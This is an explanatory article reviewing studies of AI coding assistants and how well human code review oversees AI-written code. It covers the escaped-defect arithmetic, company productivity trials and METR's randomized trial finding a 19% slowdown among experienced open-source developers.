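# What field experiments with AI coding assistants reveal about human oversight

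## How AI-written code is checked and how studies measure it

AI coding tools use large language models to write, edit and explain source code. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 84% of developers used such tools or wanted to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI now writes 75% or more of their new code. In most teams, a person still decides whether that code goes into the product. Software development has become the largest setting in which people routinely check the work of AI, and it is convenient to study because programmers keep detailed records of who changed what and when.

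A coding assistant suggests or writes code while a developer directs the work step by step. A coding agent carries out a whole programming task, editing files and running commands with little human input.

AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that would let people reliably supervise AI on work they could not easily judge unaided. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described the problem as how to make good use of limited human attention while training an AI system. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, focus instead on difficulty, and define it as the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. They propose studying it on tasks where a model does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. In their full design, participants supervise the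 model without expert help, and experts then grade the result. Their first experiment used no experts and scored the participants' answers against two existing sets of multiple-choice questions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) widens the definition to include any evaluator weaker than the system, human or not. A programmer with enough time could usually judge an AI-written change, so in software attention tends to run short before expertise does. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before experts become unable to understand it. In both cases a person makes the final decision, so the oversight is only as good as that person's ability to notice errors.

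### From request to release

Suppose an online shop accepts expired discount codes, and a developer wants to stop this. The developer types a prompt, which is a request in plain language, and the tool returns code that compares the expiry date with today's date. The prompt itself can lead to an error. If it does not mention time zones, the code will still use one, and a customer in California may lose the discount several hours early. The developer then checks the code by reading it, running the shop on a private machine, and trying an expired discount code.

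The next check is automated tests, which are short programs that run the new code on a chosen input and compare the output with the expected answer. Tests are quick and repeatable, but they help most when they come from a source independent of the code, and often they don't. According to *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), developers rarely write tests before they prompt an AI tool, and the tool produces the tests along with the code. If the code is based on a misunderstanding of the request, the tests may be based on the same one, and the code will then pass them.

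The developer now opens a pull request (PR), a proposed set of code changes for others to review before it joins the shared codebase. In code review, someone other than the author reads the pull request. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure for Google's Chrome browser, which resembles most others. The author submits the change and invites reviewers. A reviewer either approves it with the letters "lgtm", for "looks good to me", or proposes improvements. The author answers the comments or amends the code, and each amended version starts another round of review. Once the reviewers are satisfied, someone merges the change into the shared codebase. Customers use it after the next release and may find defects that everyone missed.

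In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) traced 29,585 pull requests from five families of AI tools from first draft to outcome. Nearly all dated from the middle of 2025. Automated accounts carried out 54 merges, 0.24% of all merges, and a person had already reviewed the change in 33 of them. About 90% of the pull requests from GitHub Copilot's agent entered a recorded review phase, while 76.5% of those from OpenAI's tools had none. The rules of each repository (the store that holds a project's code) explain part of the gap, since only some repositories require approval. When Chung and Hassan compared tools within the same 34 repositories, the contrast partly reversed. The logs also record an approval after thirty seconds the same way as one after a thorough reading.

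AI tools can also review code. CodeRabbit and Sourcery, for example, post comments on individual lines of a pull request. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) examined pull requests in which AI agents both contributed and reviewed the code. The data covered only the AI reviews, so they don't show whether a person also checked the code.

### What completion, chat and agents leave to the developer

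Code completion works like predictive text. As the developer types, the tool suggests the rest of the line or the next few lines, and the developer accepts or ignores them. Each check is small and comes while the surrounding code is fresh in the developer's mind. In chat, the developer asks for a function or a fix and receives a longer block of code, often with an explanation. The developer then has to put the code in the right place, run it and, if it fails, work out why.

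An agent takes over much of that labour. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent as a language model in a loop: the model chooses an action, such as editing a file or running the tests, receives the result, and continues until it treats the task as complete. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) watched 20 students use GitHub Copilot, which then offered completion and chat, and the agent OpenHands in the spring of 2025. With Copilot, the students always ran the code themselves and spent much of their time getting the programming environment to work. With OpenHands, they tended to ask the agent to run the code and explain what it had changed. One student asked whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and why. A small majority felt that they understood Copilot's output better, though the difference was not statistically significant.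 The students were new to agents and the products have since changed, but the shift in the developer's job follows from an agent's ability to run code and act on the results.

*SWE-chat* (2026), an analysis of real sessions with coding agents, reports that in 41% of cases agents wrote more than 99% of the code that developers saved to the project's history. Agents stopped to ask a clarifying question in only 3% of turns. A developer in that position is nominally the author of the change but is effectively its first reader. The agent has already made decisions, such as which time zone to use, that the developer would have faced one at a time when typing the code but now sees all at once. Chung and Hassan found that, for Cursor, Devin and Copilot, agents had also started at least 96% of pull requests. In such a workflow, the reviewer may be the first person to read the code.

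### A formula for escaped defects

A check's catch rate is the share of the defects present at that check that it finds. An escaped defect is one that passes every check and reaches the finished software. With one check by the author and one by a reviewer, the expected number of escaped defects depends on four quantities:

*escaped defects = changes × defects per change × (1 − author's catch rate) × (1 − reviewer's catch rate)*

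An invented example shows how the volume of code and the checks on it interact. A team produces 100 changes with an average of 0.5 defects each, or 50 defects in all. The authors catch 60% of them, the reviewers catch half of the remaining 20, and 10 escape. Then the team adopts an AI tool and produces 30% more changes. The defect rate stays the same and the authors still catch 60%, but the reviewers have more to read and now catch only 30% of what reaches them. Of 65 defects, 26 get past the authors, the reviewers catch 7.8, and 18.2 escape.

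Output rose by 30%, but escaped defects rose by 82% because reviewers also missed a larger share of defects. That share grew from 50% to 70%, a factor of 1.4, and multiplying it by the 1.3-fold increase in changes gives 1.82. The increase in output alone would have left 13 escaped defects, and the increase in the share missed alone would have left 14.

Meanwhile, the number of defects the reviewers find has fallen from 10 to 7.8. A manager who watched only that figure might wrongly conclude that the tool writes cleaner code. The same figure could come from another invented team where the tool does write cleaner code. If it cut defects to 0.3 per change and reviewers still caught half, they would also find 7.8, and only 7.8 would escape.

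| Invented case (authors catch 60% throughout) | Changes | Defects per change | Defects reaching review | Reviewer's catch rate | Found in review | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 100 | 0.5 | 20 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| More changes, weaker review | 130 | 0.5 | 26 | 30% | 7.8 | 18.2 |
| More changes, cleaner code | 130 | 0.3 | 15.6 | 50% | 7.8 | 7.8 |

The formula simplifies checking by treating a crash and a spelling mistake alike, counting automated tests as part of the author's check, and assuming that whoever finds a defect also repairs it. An AI reviewer would add one more factor of the same form. The reviewer's catch rate has to refer to the defects that the author missed. Those are probably harder to see than the average defect, so a rate that researchers measure on unchecked code may be too high.

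False alarms are missing too, and they can be a burden. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) planted 65 defects in scientific code and included 69 clean changes as controls. Automated gates and an AI reviewer checked the code, with no people involved. Of the 65 defects, 47 reached the AI reviewer, which rejected 46, two of them for reasons other than the planted defect. Eight models tested in the reviewer's role detected between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 clean changes. The models that detected the most defects also rejected the most good code. A catch rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate, since a reviewer that rejected everything would catch every defect.

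### Why counts do not reveal a catch rate

That team could compute a catch rate because it had planted the defects and knew how many there were. In ordinary software work, nobody knows the total. Statisticians met the same problem long ago in factory inspection, and *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017) describes it mathematically. In the paper's model, the number of defects per item follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, and an inspector detects each defect with probability *p*. The distribution of the inspector's counts then depends only on the product λ*p*. For example, an average of ten defects per item with a 40% catch rate and an average of five with an 80% catch rate both give an average of four finds, and the same inspector cannot distinguish the two cases by counting more items.

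A second inspector makes it possible to estimate how many defects remain, provided that the two work independently. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecologists who estimate animal populations. In an invented example, one reviewer finds 12 defects, another finds 10, and 6 are the same. The first has found 6 of the second's 10, which suggests a catch rate of 60%. Twelve defects at that rate imply about 20 in total. The two have found 16 between them, so about 4 remain. Gadrich and Katriel show that the calculation is possible even without matching individual defects, by using the tendency of both inspectors' counts to rise and fall together across items, but this requires more items for the same precision.

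Code review seldom supplies the data needed to estimate how many defects remain. A pull request may have only one reviewer, and when there are several, each can usually read the others' comments, so their findings aren't independent. If two reviewers miss the same difficult defects, their findings overlap too much and the estimate is too low. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates.

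The number of review comments is an even less reliable guide than the number of bugs found, because many comments aren't about bugs. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* (2025) cites earlier work by Beller and colleagues in which 75% of the issues in code review concerned maintainability, meaning how easily others can read and change the code, and 25% concerned what the code does. Other comments are meant to help the reviewer or someone else understand the code. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), these made up 31% of human comments on human-written code and 17% on agent-written code. A drop in total comments could therefore come from fewer questions, with no change in the number of bugs found.

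Bug reports after release are also incomplete, because users report only the defects they run into, and how many they run into depends on how they use the software. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) calls that pattern of use notoriously hard to estimate. Before AI assistants existed, Krutauz and colleagues tested whether review records predicted later bug reports in Chrome and in the programming toolkit Qt. Statistical models that left out the number of reviewers, the length of discussion and similar measures fitted the data at least as well as models that included them. Past defects and the size of a component were better predictors. This is fairly strong evidence against judging the quality of checking by the amount of review activity, but only weak evidence against review itself, since teams may well review their most troublesome code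 hardest.

### What each kind of study can establish

A randomized controlled trial (RCT) assigns people or tasks by chance to work with or without the tool. This makes the two groups alike on average, even in respects nobody measured, so a difference larger than luck would produce must come from the tool. Bodkin and colleagues describe an RCT by Shen and Tamkin (2026), who studied developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. The developers who had AI help understood less, and random assignment let Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the AI rather than to weaker learners being more likely to ask for help. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, list controlled experiments that found speedups of 21% to 56% on isolated tasks, and a field study that found a 19% slowdown among experienced open-source developers. These results can all be correct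 because each one, like Shen and Tamkin's, holds for the people, tasks and version of the tool studied.

Laboratory experiments let researchers control the code under review, and many also randomize. Because researchers can know how many defects the code contains, they can calculate the share that reviewers catch. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, put 48 issues into 12 small programs and had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews, some starting from an automatically generated review and some without one. These conditions were less realistic than ordinary work, since the programs ran from 75 to 528 lines and no reviewer had a colleague waiting or a product to protect. The catch rate also depends on which defects the researchers choose. Tufano and colleagues left out errors that were very easy to detect, such as bugs that crash the program, and most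 of the issues they included concerned how the code was written and documented rather than outright malfunctions.

Neither design suits a company that has already given the tool to everyone who wants it. He and colleagues studied the records of such a company, which covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Early adopters had been more productive even before adopting the tools, so simply comparing users with non-users would have overstated AI's effect. The researchers instead used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares changes among developers who adopt a tool with changes over the same period among those who have not yet adopted it. If the whole company opens 10% more pull requests one month and a new adopter's count rises by more than that, only the excess counts as an effect of adoption.

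The estimate depends on the assumption of parallel trends, meaning that without the tool, adopters would have changed as their colleagues did. He and colleagues found no upward drift in the months before adoption, which supports this assumption. But the records cannot show whether a developer also decided to work differently in the month they installed the tool. The estimated rise at adoption also varied with the statistical method, from about 14% to about 42%. The design covers more than two years of real work, so it can show consequences that a short laboratory experiment cannot. It is still limited to what the company recorded, which for quality meant reversals of merged changes and follow-up repairs. He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability.

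Comparing studies is harder still because they rarely measure the same thing. Wittig and colleagues reviewed 45 papers on AI assistants and developer productivity and found 187 distinct markers, their word for anything a study uses to represent productivity or a related outcome. The typical paper used about five. Time was the most common subject, but even task completion time was reported as minutes, percentage changes, ratings on an agreement scale or remarks in interviews. Answers to some questions could not distinguish harm from no effect, because a developer who disagrees that AI has improved their productivity may have noticed either a loss or no change.

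Among the results that Wittig and colleagues classified, 71% of those based on developers' own perceptions were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measures. Background factors that might have distorted results, such as a developer's experience or the complexity of the task, got little attention. The review identified 44 of them, but 21 came from a single paper. Code quality was among the larger categories, and a notable part of it consisted of bug and issue measures, including raw counts. Such a count could fall because the code got better or because the checking got worse, as in the example of the two invented teams that each had 7.8 finds.

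## Trials that found faster work and more output

### Timed tasks

Early trials measured how quickly programmers could finish a single task. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) ran a trial in May and June 2022, just before GitHub released Copilot to the general public. They hired 95 freelancers and gave 45 of them, chosen at random, access to Copilot, which then offered only code completion. Everyone had to write a simple web server in JavaScript. The clock stopped when their code first passed all 12 automated tests, which they could read but not change.

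The 35 people in each group who finished took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a reduction of 55.8%. The 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) was 21% to 89%. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. Participants therefore had good reason to stop once the tests passed rather than look for errors that the tests missed. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study code quality, and that it could fall if programmers gave the code less attention. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub.

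Two years later, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a task closer to their daily work. Starting from ten files and 474 lines of unfamiliar code, the engineers had to use the company's internal tools to add a service that logged messages. A randomly chosen half had AI features that completed code, adapted pasted code and edited code on request. The engineers with these features took 96 minutes on average, while the others took 114.

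After adjusting for seniority, daily coding hours and previous use of AI, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI reduced the time spent on the task by 21%. This estimate is not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 40% less time to 3% more, but the unadjusted difference is (p = 0.038). AI probably sped up the work, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The task again ended when all tests passed, and this time the participants had to update some of the test files themselves.

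### Three company trials

A developer who finishes one exercise sooner may not get more done in an ordinary week, which also includes meetings, planning and waiting for colleagues. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed trials of Copilot that three companies ran during normal work in 2022 and 2023. They mainly measured how many pull requests each developer completed per week, treating each one as a completed task.

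The three companies randomized access differently. Microsoft offered Copilot to about half of 1,746 developers in September 2022, selecting some individually and others by team. It ended the trial early, in April 2023, because developers in the control group were asking for the tool. Accenture, a consulting firm, offered Copilot to 61% of 320 developers in Southeast Asia for five months, with training and encouragement from managers. An anonymous electronics manufacturer gave Copilot to all 3,054 participants but randomized the start date, so some teams had it up to six weeks before others. After exclusions, such as people who had changed jobs, 4,867 developers remained across the three companies.

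Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails in February 2023 raised the figure to 42.5%. Because developers chose whether to sign up, Cui and colleagues used an instrumental-variable estimate, which compared everyone who had the offer with everyone who did not and scaled up the difference to account for those who never signed up.

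Microsoft's first 29 weeks illustrate this scaling. Developers offered Copilot completed 3.9% more pull requests than those who weren't, and their rate of Copilot use was about 18 percentage points higher on average. If the offer affected only people who used Copilot, its effect on them was 3.9 divided by 0.18, or about 22%. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in an estimate, grows by the same factor, from 3.8 points to 22. To reduce it, Cui and colleagues used a longer period for their main results and gave more weight to weeks in which the groups differed more in their use of Copilot.

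The pooled result is a 26.08% increase in completed pull requests, with a standard error of 10.3 points. Two standard errors either way give a range of roughly 6% to 46%. The table shows each company's estimates, with standard errors in brackets. A build is an attempt to turn the code into a program that runs, and it fails if the code contains certain kinds of error.

| Company | Developers | Pull requests | Builds | Share of builds that succeed | Weight in pooled pull-request figure |
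|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | +27.4% (12.9) | +23.2% (14.2) | −1.3% (4.2) | 64% |
| Accenture | 316 | +17.9% (18.7) | +92.4% (26.8) | −17.4% (7.1) | 30% |
| Anonymous manufacturer | 3,030 | +54.0% (42.6) | no data | no data | 6% |
| Pooled | 4,867 | +26.1% (10.3) | +38.4% (12.6) | −5.5% (3.6) | 100% |

The weights in the last column are larger for companies with smaller standard errors. The manufacturer accounted for 62% of the developers but only 6% of the weight, because its teams differed in access for such a short time. The pooled estimate therefore mainly reflects Microsoft, the only company where the increase in pull requests was statistically significant by itself.

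Accenture had also abandoned an earlier trial in April 2023, when it laid off 42% of the participants. Among the 204 who remained, pull requests fell by an estimated 39%, with a standard error of 37 points. Including this trial lowers the pooled gain to 21%. Peng (2024) registered the three main trials in *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work* only after they had ended, and so had not publicly committed to a main outcome before the results came in.

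An effect of this size would be easy to miss in a smaller trial. *Dear Diary* (2024) enrolled more than 200 engineers at a large software company and gave a random group of them Copilot for three weeks. It found no measurable change in lines of code, pull requests or coding hours, according to LinearB, a vendor of software for engineering managers. Even the much larger company trials were imprecise, so this result does little to contradict them.

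### Whether beginners gain more

Cui and colleagues report larger gains for less experienced developers, using data that only Microsoft supplied. Pull requests rose by 39% among developers who had been at the company for less than the median time and by 13% among the rest. They rose by 40% among junior staff and 7% among senior staff. Neither gap is statistically significant (p = 0.21 and p = 0.13), although builds and commits (the smaller steps in which developers save their work) showed the same pattern. There is firmer evidence that newer employees were more likely to try Copilot. By the end of the period, 82% of them had tried it, compared with 72% of longer-serving employees.

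Other studies have mixed results on who gains. Peng and colleagues found a similar tendency among freelancers, which was also not statistically significant. In the Google trial, more senior engineers seemed to benefit slightly more, but that difference was not significant either. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes research that estimated a 3.6% productivity gain from AI by the end of 2024 and attributed all of it to experienced programmers. In a trial by the research organisation METR, experienced developers working on their own open-source projects took longer with AI.

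Beginners are likely to find it hardest to recognise a bad suggestion, which matters for oversight. At Microsoft, developers with low output before the trial accepted 25.9% of Copilot's suggestions, and those with high output accepted 24.2%. The difference is statistically significant but small. The low-output developers may have checked suggestions less carefully, or they may have had simpler tasks on which the suggestions were more often right.

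### Company records without random assignment

Cui and colleagues also made a difference-in-differences comparison that ignored the random assignment. This lowered the estimated pooled gain from 26% to 6% but raised the estimate for Accenture from 18% to 53%. The randomized estimates are noisy, so chance may explain part of these gaps, but the gaps are still a reason for caution about studies without random assignment.

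*Generative AI and labour productivity* (Gambacorta, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a Bank for International Settlements study, examined the launch of CodeFuse, a coding assistant, at the Chinese technology company Ant Group in September 2023. Two departments with 335 programmers received it six weeks before general release. The researchers compared them with 884 programmers in other departments, who did not know about the tool, matching people with similar experience, rank and past output. They estimated that CodeFuse increased the number of lines of code by 55%. The increase was 67% among programmers with a year's experience or less, and was not statistically significant among the others.

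The paper calls this a field experiment, but Gambacorta used the more accurate term "quasi-experiment" in a keynote speech. Matching makes the individuals comparable, but not their departments. During a period that included a week-long public holiday, output rose in the two departments with CodeFuse and fell in the others. A deadline or a new project in either of those two departments could have caused part of the difference.

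Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks in 2025. They compared each engineer's weeks of Copilot use with the same person's weeks of no use, which removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as skill or seniority. They also held constant the hours spent in code editors and web browsers. Engineers completed 21% more pull requests in weeks of light use than in weeks of no use, 39% more in weeks of moderate use and 40.5% more in weeks of heavy use.

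That last figure has a standard error of only 1.6 points, far smaller than in the company trials, but it is weaker evidence of cause because the engineers decided when to use Copilot. Suppose an engineer spends one week on a routine feature that suits Copilot, using it often and opening several pull requests. The next week, the engineer traces an obscure fault, using Copilot little and opening one pull request. Copilot use and pull requests would then rise and fall together even if the tool saved no time. More data of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

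Heilman and colleagues explicitly assume that, once they account for the person, the week and the hours, nothing else drives both Copilot use and output. They can't test this directly, but they tested several rival explanations. If busy periods for a whole team were responsible, an engineer's Copilot use should also predict teammates' output, but it predicted a rise of only 1% to 2%. If general enthusiasm for AI were responsible, using Microsoft's AI features in Word or Outlook should predict more pull requests, but it barely did. These results make a real effect more plausible but, as the researchers acknowledge, don't rule out easier tasks or bursts of motivation as explanations. A randomized trial would rule these out, but by 2025 Copilot was so widespread at Microsoft that running one would have meant taking an established tool away from people.

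### How output can rise without more finished work

Even a randomized trial can only show an effect on what it measures. Lines of code are an especially poor measure, because good programmers often solve a problem with fewer of them. To reject expired discount codes in an online shop, one developer might add a single line that calls an existing date check, while an AI tool might write a new 20-line function that does the same thing. Measured in lines, the AI tool's output would be 20 times as large for the same result, and a reviewer would have more to read.

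At Ant Group, the lines CodeFuse wrote accounted directly for an 11% to 18% increase in output, depending on whether the researchers counted lines or words. They suggest that the rest of the total increase came from time saved, which they did not measure.

Developers may make more commits just because they save their work more often, or more pull requests just because they split one change into three. Cui and colleagues argue that the size of a pull request stays fairly stable within a company because it is set by custom. This is plausible for code completion, although a new tool could also change the custom. Comparisons between companies are less reliable. Before the trials, developers at Microsoft completed 0.86 pull requests a week and those at Accenture completed 0.13, partly because Accenture's developers change clients' live systems and each change goes through several stages of review.

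Heilman and colleagues grouped pull requests by the number of files they changed to check whether engineers were splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The increase was largest among pull requests that changed seven or more files, which rose by 70% in weeks of heavy use. This is good evidence against splitting, which should have mainly increased the number of small pull requests. It does not rule out padding, since an AI tool may edit more files than the task requires.

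*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, provides the clearest evidence that these counts exaggerate the gains. The study matched each adopter of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, so it too is observational. Developers who adopted completion and two kinds of coding agent produced about 17 times as many lines of code as before. Their commits rose by 180%, pull requests by about 150%, and releases, the versions that users can install, by only 30%. The study also found more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

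Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing pull requests and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one can replace the other only to a small extent. At zero, extra code would be useless without a matching increase in human work. Some of the additional code may also have been worth little, and the study has no direct measure of quality that could separate the two explanations. The reviewer's job changes in either case, because if lines of code rise 17-fold and pull requests 2.5-fold, the average pull request is roughly seven times as long.

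Newer company studies still rely on these counts. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) examines Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and Copilot CLI in early 2026. According to Larridin, a software vendor, the paper's main finding is a 24% increase in merged pull requests, which the paper distinguishes from the value delivered.

### What the trials recorded about errors and checking

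Under the formula for escaped defects, a team that produces 26% more changes will let more defects escape unless either the number of defects per change or the share of defects that checks miss falls by about 21%. None of these studies measured either quantity, and the two timed experiments recorded little about correctness beyond whether the tests passed.

Cui and colleagues came closest by measuring the share of builds that succeeded. It hardly changed at Microsoft but fell by 17% at Accenture, from about 51% to about 42%. DevClass (2024) reports that GitHub announced an 84% increase in successful builds from a randomized trial at Accenture. The two accounts may cover different developers, but they need not conflict, because the total number of builds also rose. On Cui and colleagues' estimates, 100 builds before Copilot would become about 192, with successful builds rising from 51 to 81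 and failed builds from 49 to 111. A failed build at least exposes an error, and developers may have been using builds to test suggestions they weren't sure of. Code that builds successfully can still contain errors, such as accepting expired discount codes.

Cui and colleagues also had review records for Microsoft. The share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10%, from an average of 60% to roughly 66%. They interpret this as a positive sign about quality, but less careful reviewers would also approve more often. The number of comments rose by an estimated 23%, but the standard error was 28 points, so it may actually have fallen. They conclude that they found no evidence of worse code at Microsoft and that effects on quality may differ between companies.

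Gambacorta and colleagues recorded how programmers responded to each suggestion from CodeFuse. Programmers used between 15% and 20% of the suggestions, so they were selective. Senior programmers spent about as long reading a suggestion as junior ones did. But the researchers did not assess whether the suggestions were correct, so they could not tell sensible acceptance from over-reliance, which means accepting output that the programmer would have rejected after adequate checking.

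Heilman and colleagues counted pull requests and reviews, but not defects. In weeks when engineers used Copilot more, they also reviewed more of their colleagues' changes, which suggests that they were not writing more code by neglecting review. But the comparison holds hours in the editor and browser constant, so if engineers wrote and reviewed more changes, they spent less time on each one on average. They may have saved time on typing, on checking, or on both.

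## The METR trials: a measured slowdown and a mistaken sense of speed

### Choosing the tasks before tossing the coin

Counts of pull requests or lines of code can rise without more work being finished. METR, which evaluates AI models, avoided this problem by having developers choose their tasks before it randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) timed 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks in the first half of 2025. The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI.

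All 16 developers contributed regularly to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour, so unlike the freelancers in the trial by Peng and colleagues, they had no financial reason to stop as soon as the code passed its tests.

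Each developer listed work that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and tried to split anything longer than two hours into smaller tasks. They predicted how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use generative AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the strongest models of the time.

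The developers worked through their lists in any order they liked and usually recorded their screens. They submitted each change as a pull request, made any revisions the reviewer asked for, and logged their working time before and after review.

Because the tasks were listed before random assignment, AI could not inflate the amount of work counted. A developer who split one task into three pull requests had still completed one task, and AI could change only the time it took.

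Becker and colleagues defined the effect of AI as

*S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time with AI disallowed] − 1*

where E stands for the expected, or average, time. A value of −50% would mean that tasks take half as long with AI, and +100% that they take twice as long. Simply dividing the two observed averages gives +34%, but the coin tosses happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Developers had predicted that those tasks would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the rest. The main estimate corrects for this with a regression:

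*log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(predicted time without AI) + error*

Here AI equals 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise, so β compares tasks of the same predicted difficulty with and without AI allowed. Converting back from logarithms gives S = e^β − 1. The estimate of β was about 0.17, which makes S about 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. Allowing AI therefore probably slowed these developers down, but the size of the slowdown is uncertain.

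### What the developers believed

Before the tasks began, the developers expected AI to save them time, and in a survey at the end they still thought it had. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result and offered them money for accuracy. None of the machine learning experts predicted a slowdown.

| Judgement or measurement | Change in task time | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
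|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

The developers had logged their own hours, so they had a record of how long each task took, but they could not observe how long the same task would have taken with AI instead of without it, or the reverse. Their predictions were still quite informative about which tasks would take longer. The correlation between predicted and actual time was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

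The developers also had some sense of where AI would help. There was no slowdown on tasks where they had predicted a time saving of at least a third, and the slowdown grew as the predicted saving shrank. But they were too optimistic overall, expecting AI to save time on many tasks where it slowed them down.

Developers may have overestimated their speed partly because AI made the work feel easier. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and another had not really thought about some of the problems, though a third noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Developers also spent a somewhat larger share of their time idle when they could use AI, and idle time may be easy to forget. Becker and colleagues did not test either explanation directly.

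### Whether checking caused the slowdown

Developers may have lost time because they checked the AI's work thoroughly, which would be the most reassuring explanation for human oversight. Some of the evidence fits. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code, and all of them said they needed to modify it. More than half often made major changes. They accepted fewer than 44% of the pieces of code that Cursor generated.

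Labellers went through 143 hours of screen recordings and noted what the developer was doing, to within about ten seconds. In the 44 usable recordings of AI-allowed tasks, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it, and they also spent time writing prompts. They spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information than they did without AI.

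Checking AI output probably contributed to the slowdown, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 minutes with it, the 9% of time spent reviewing and cleaning up AI output comes to about 11 minutes. Without that work, and with nothing else changed, the task would still take 108 minutes. This calculation is rough because the labellers prioritised shorter recordings. The 9% also leaves out some checking of AI code, since testing and debugging had a separate category. On the other hand, it includes cleaning up code, which is repair rather than checking, and developers who work without AI also review their own code.

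The low acceptance rate may have mattered more, because a rejected suggestion takes time and leaves the work undone. For example, a developer might be able to write a function by hand in, say, 10 minutes. Asking an AI tool for it, waiting and reading the result might take 5 minutes. If the code is good, it needs another 3 minutes of tidying. If it is bad, the developer discards it and still spends 10 minutes writing the function.

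With an acceptance rate of 44%, the average time is 5 + 0.44 × 3 + 0.56 × 10, or 11.9 minutes, which is 19% longer than the 10 minutes it takes by hand. To break even, the developer would have to find about 71% of the suggestions acceptable. Other timings would give other figures, but the developer could still save the reading time only by letting bad code through. The underlying problem is that the tool produces so much bad code. One developer in the trial spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding every change and starting again by hand.

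The extra time does not seem to have improved the code, or to have gone into fixing worse code after review. Pull requests looked similar in quality whether or not AI was allowed. Developers spent an average of 15 minutes on changes after review when AI was allowed and 9 minutes when it was not, but the difference is not statistically significant. These results suggest that developers worked on AI-generated code until it met their usual standard. But Becker and colleagues neither planted defects nor counted the ones that remained, so nobody can calculate from the trial what share of defects the developers caught.

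### METR's explanation and the objections to it

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was that the developers knew their projects very well, which left AI with less to contribute. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they had often done before and on tasks for which they needed little documentation. Another cause was that the projects were large and complex. Developers described AI tools editing unrelated parts of a file.

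Much of the developers' knowledge was unwritten, so the tools did not have it. One developer explained that a particular line had to stay because of an unusual case of backwards compatibility, the requirement that new code keep working with older programs or data, and that a model could not have this information. Unreliable AI output was another cause of the slowdown.

The remaining cause, over-optimism, helps explain why the slowdown persisted. Developers could ignore AI whenever it was slowing them down, so being allowed to use it should not have made them slower. They kept using it because they thought it was helping. The evidence for each of these causes is only suggestive, because the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

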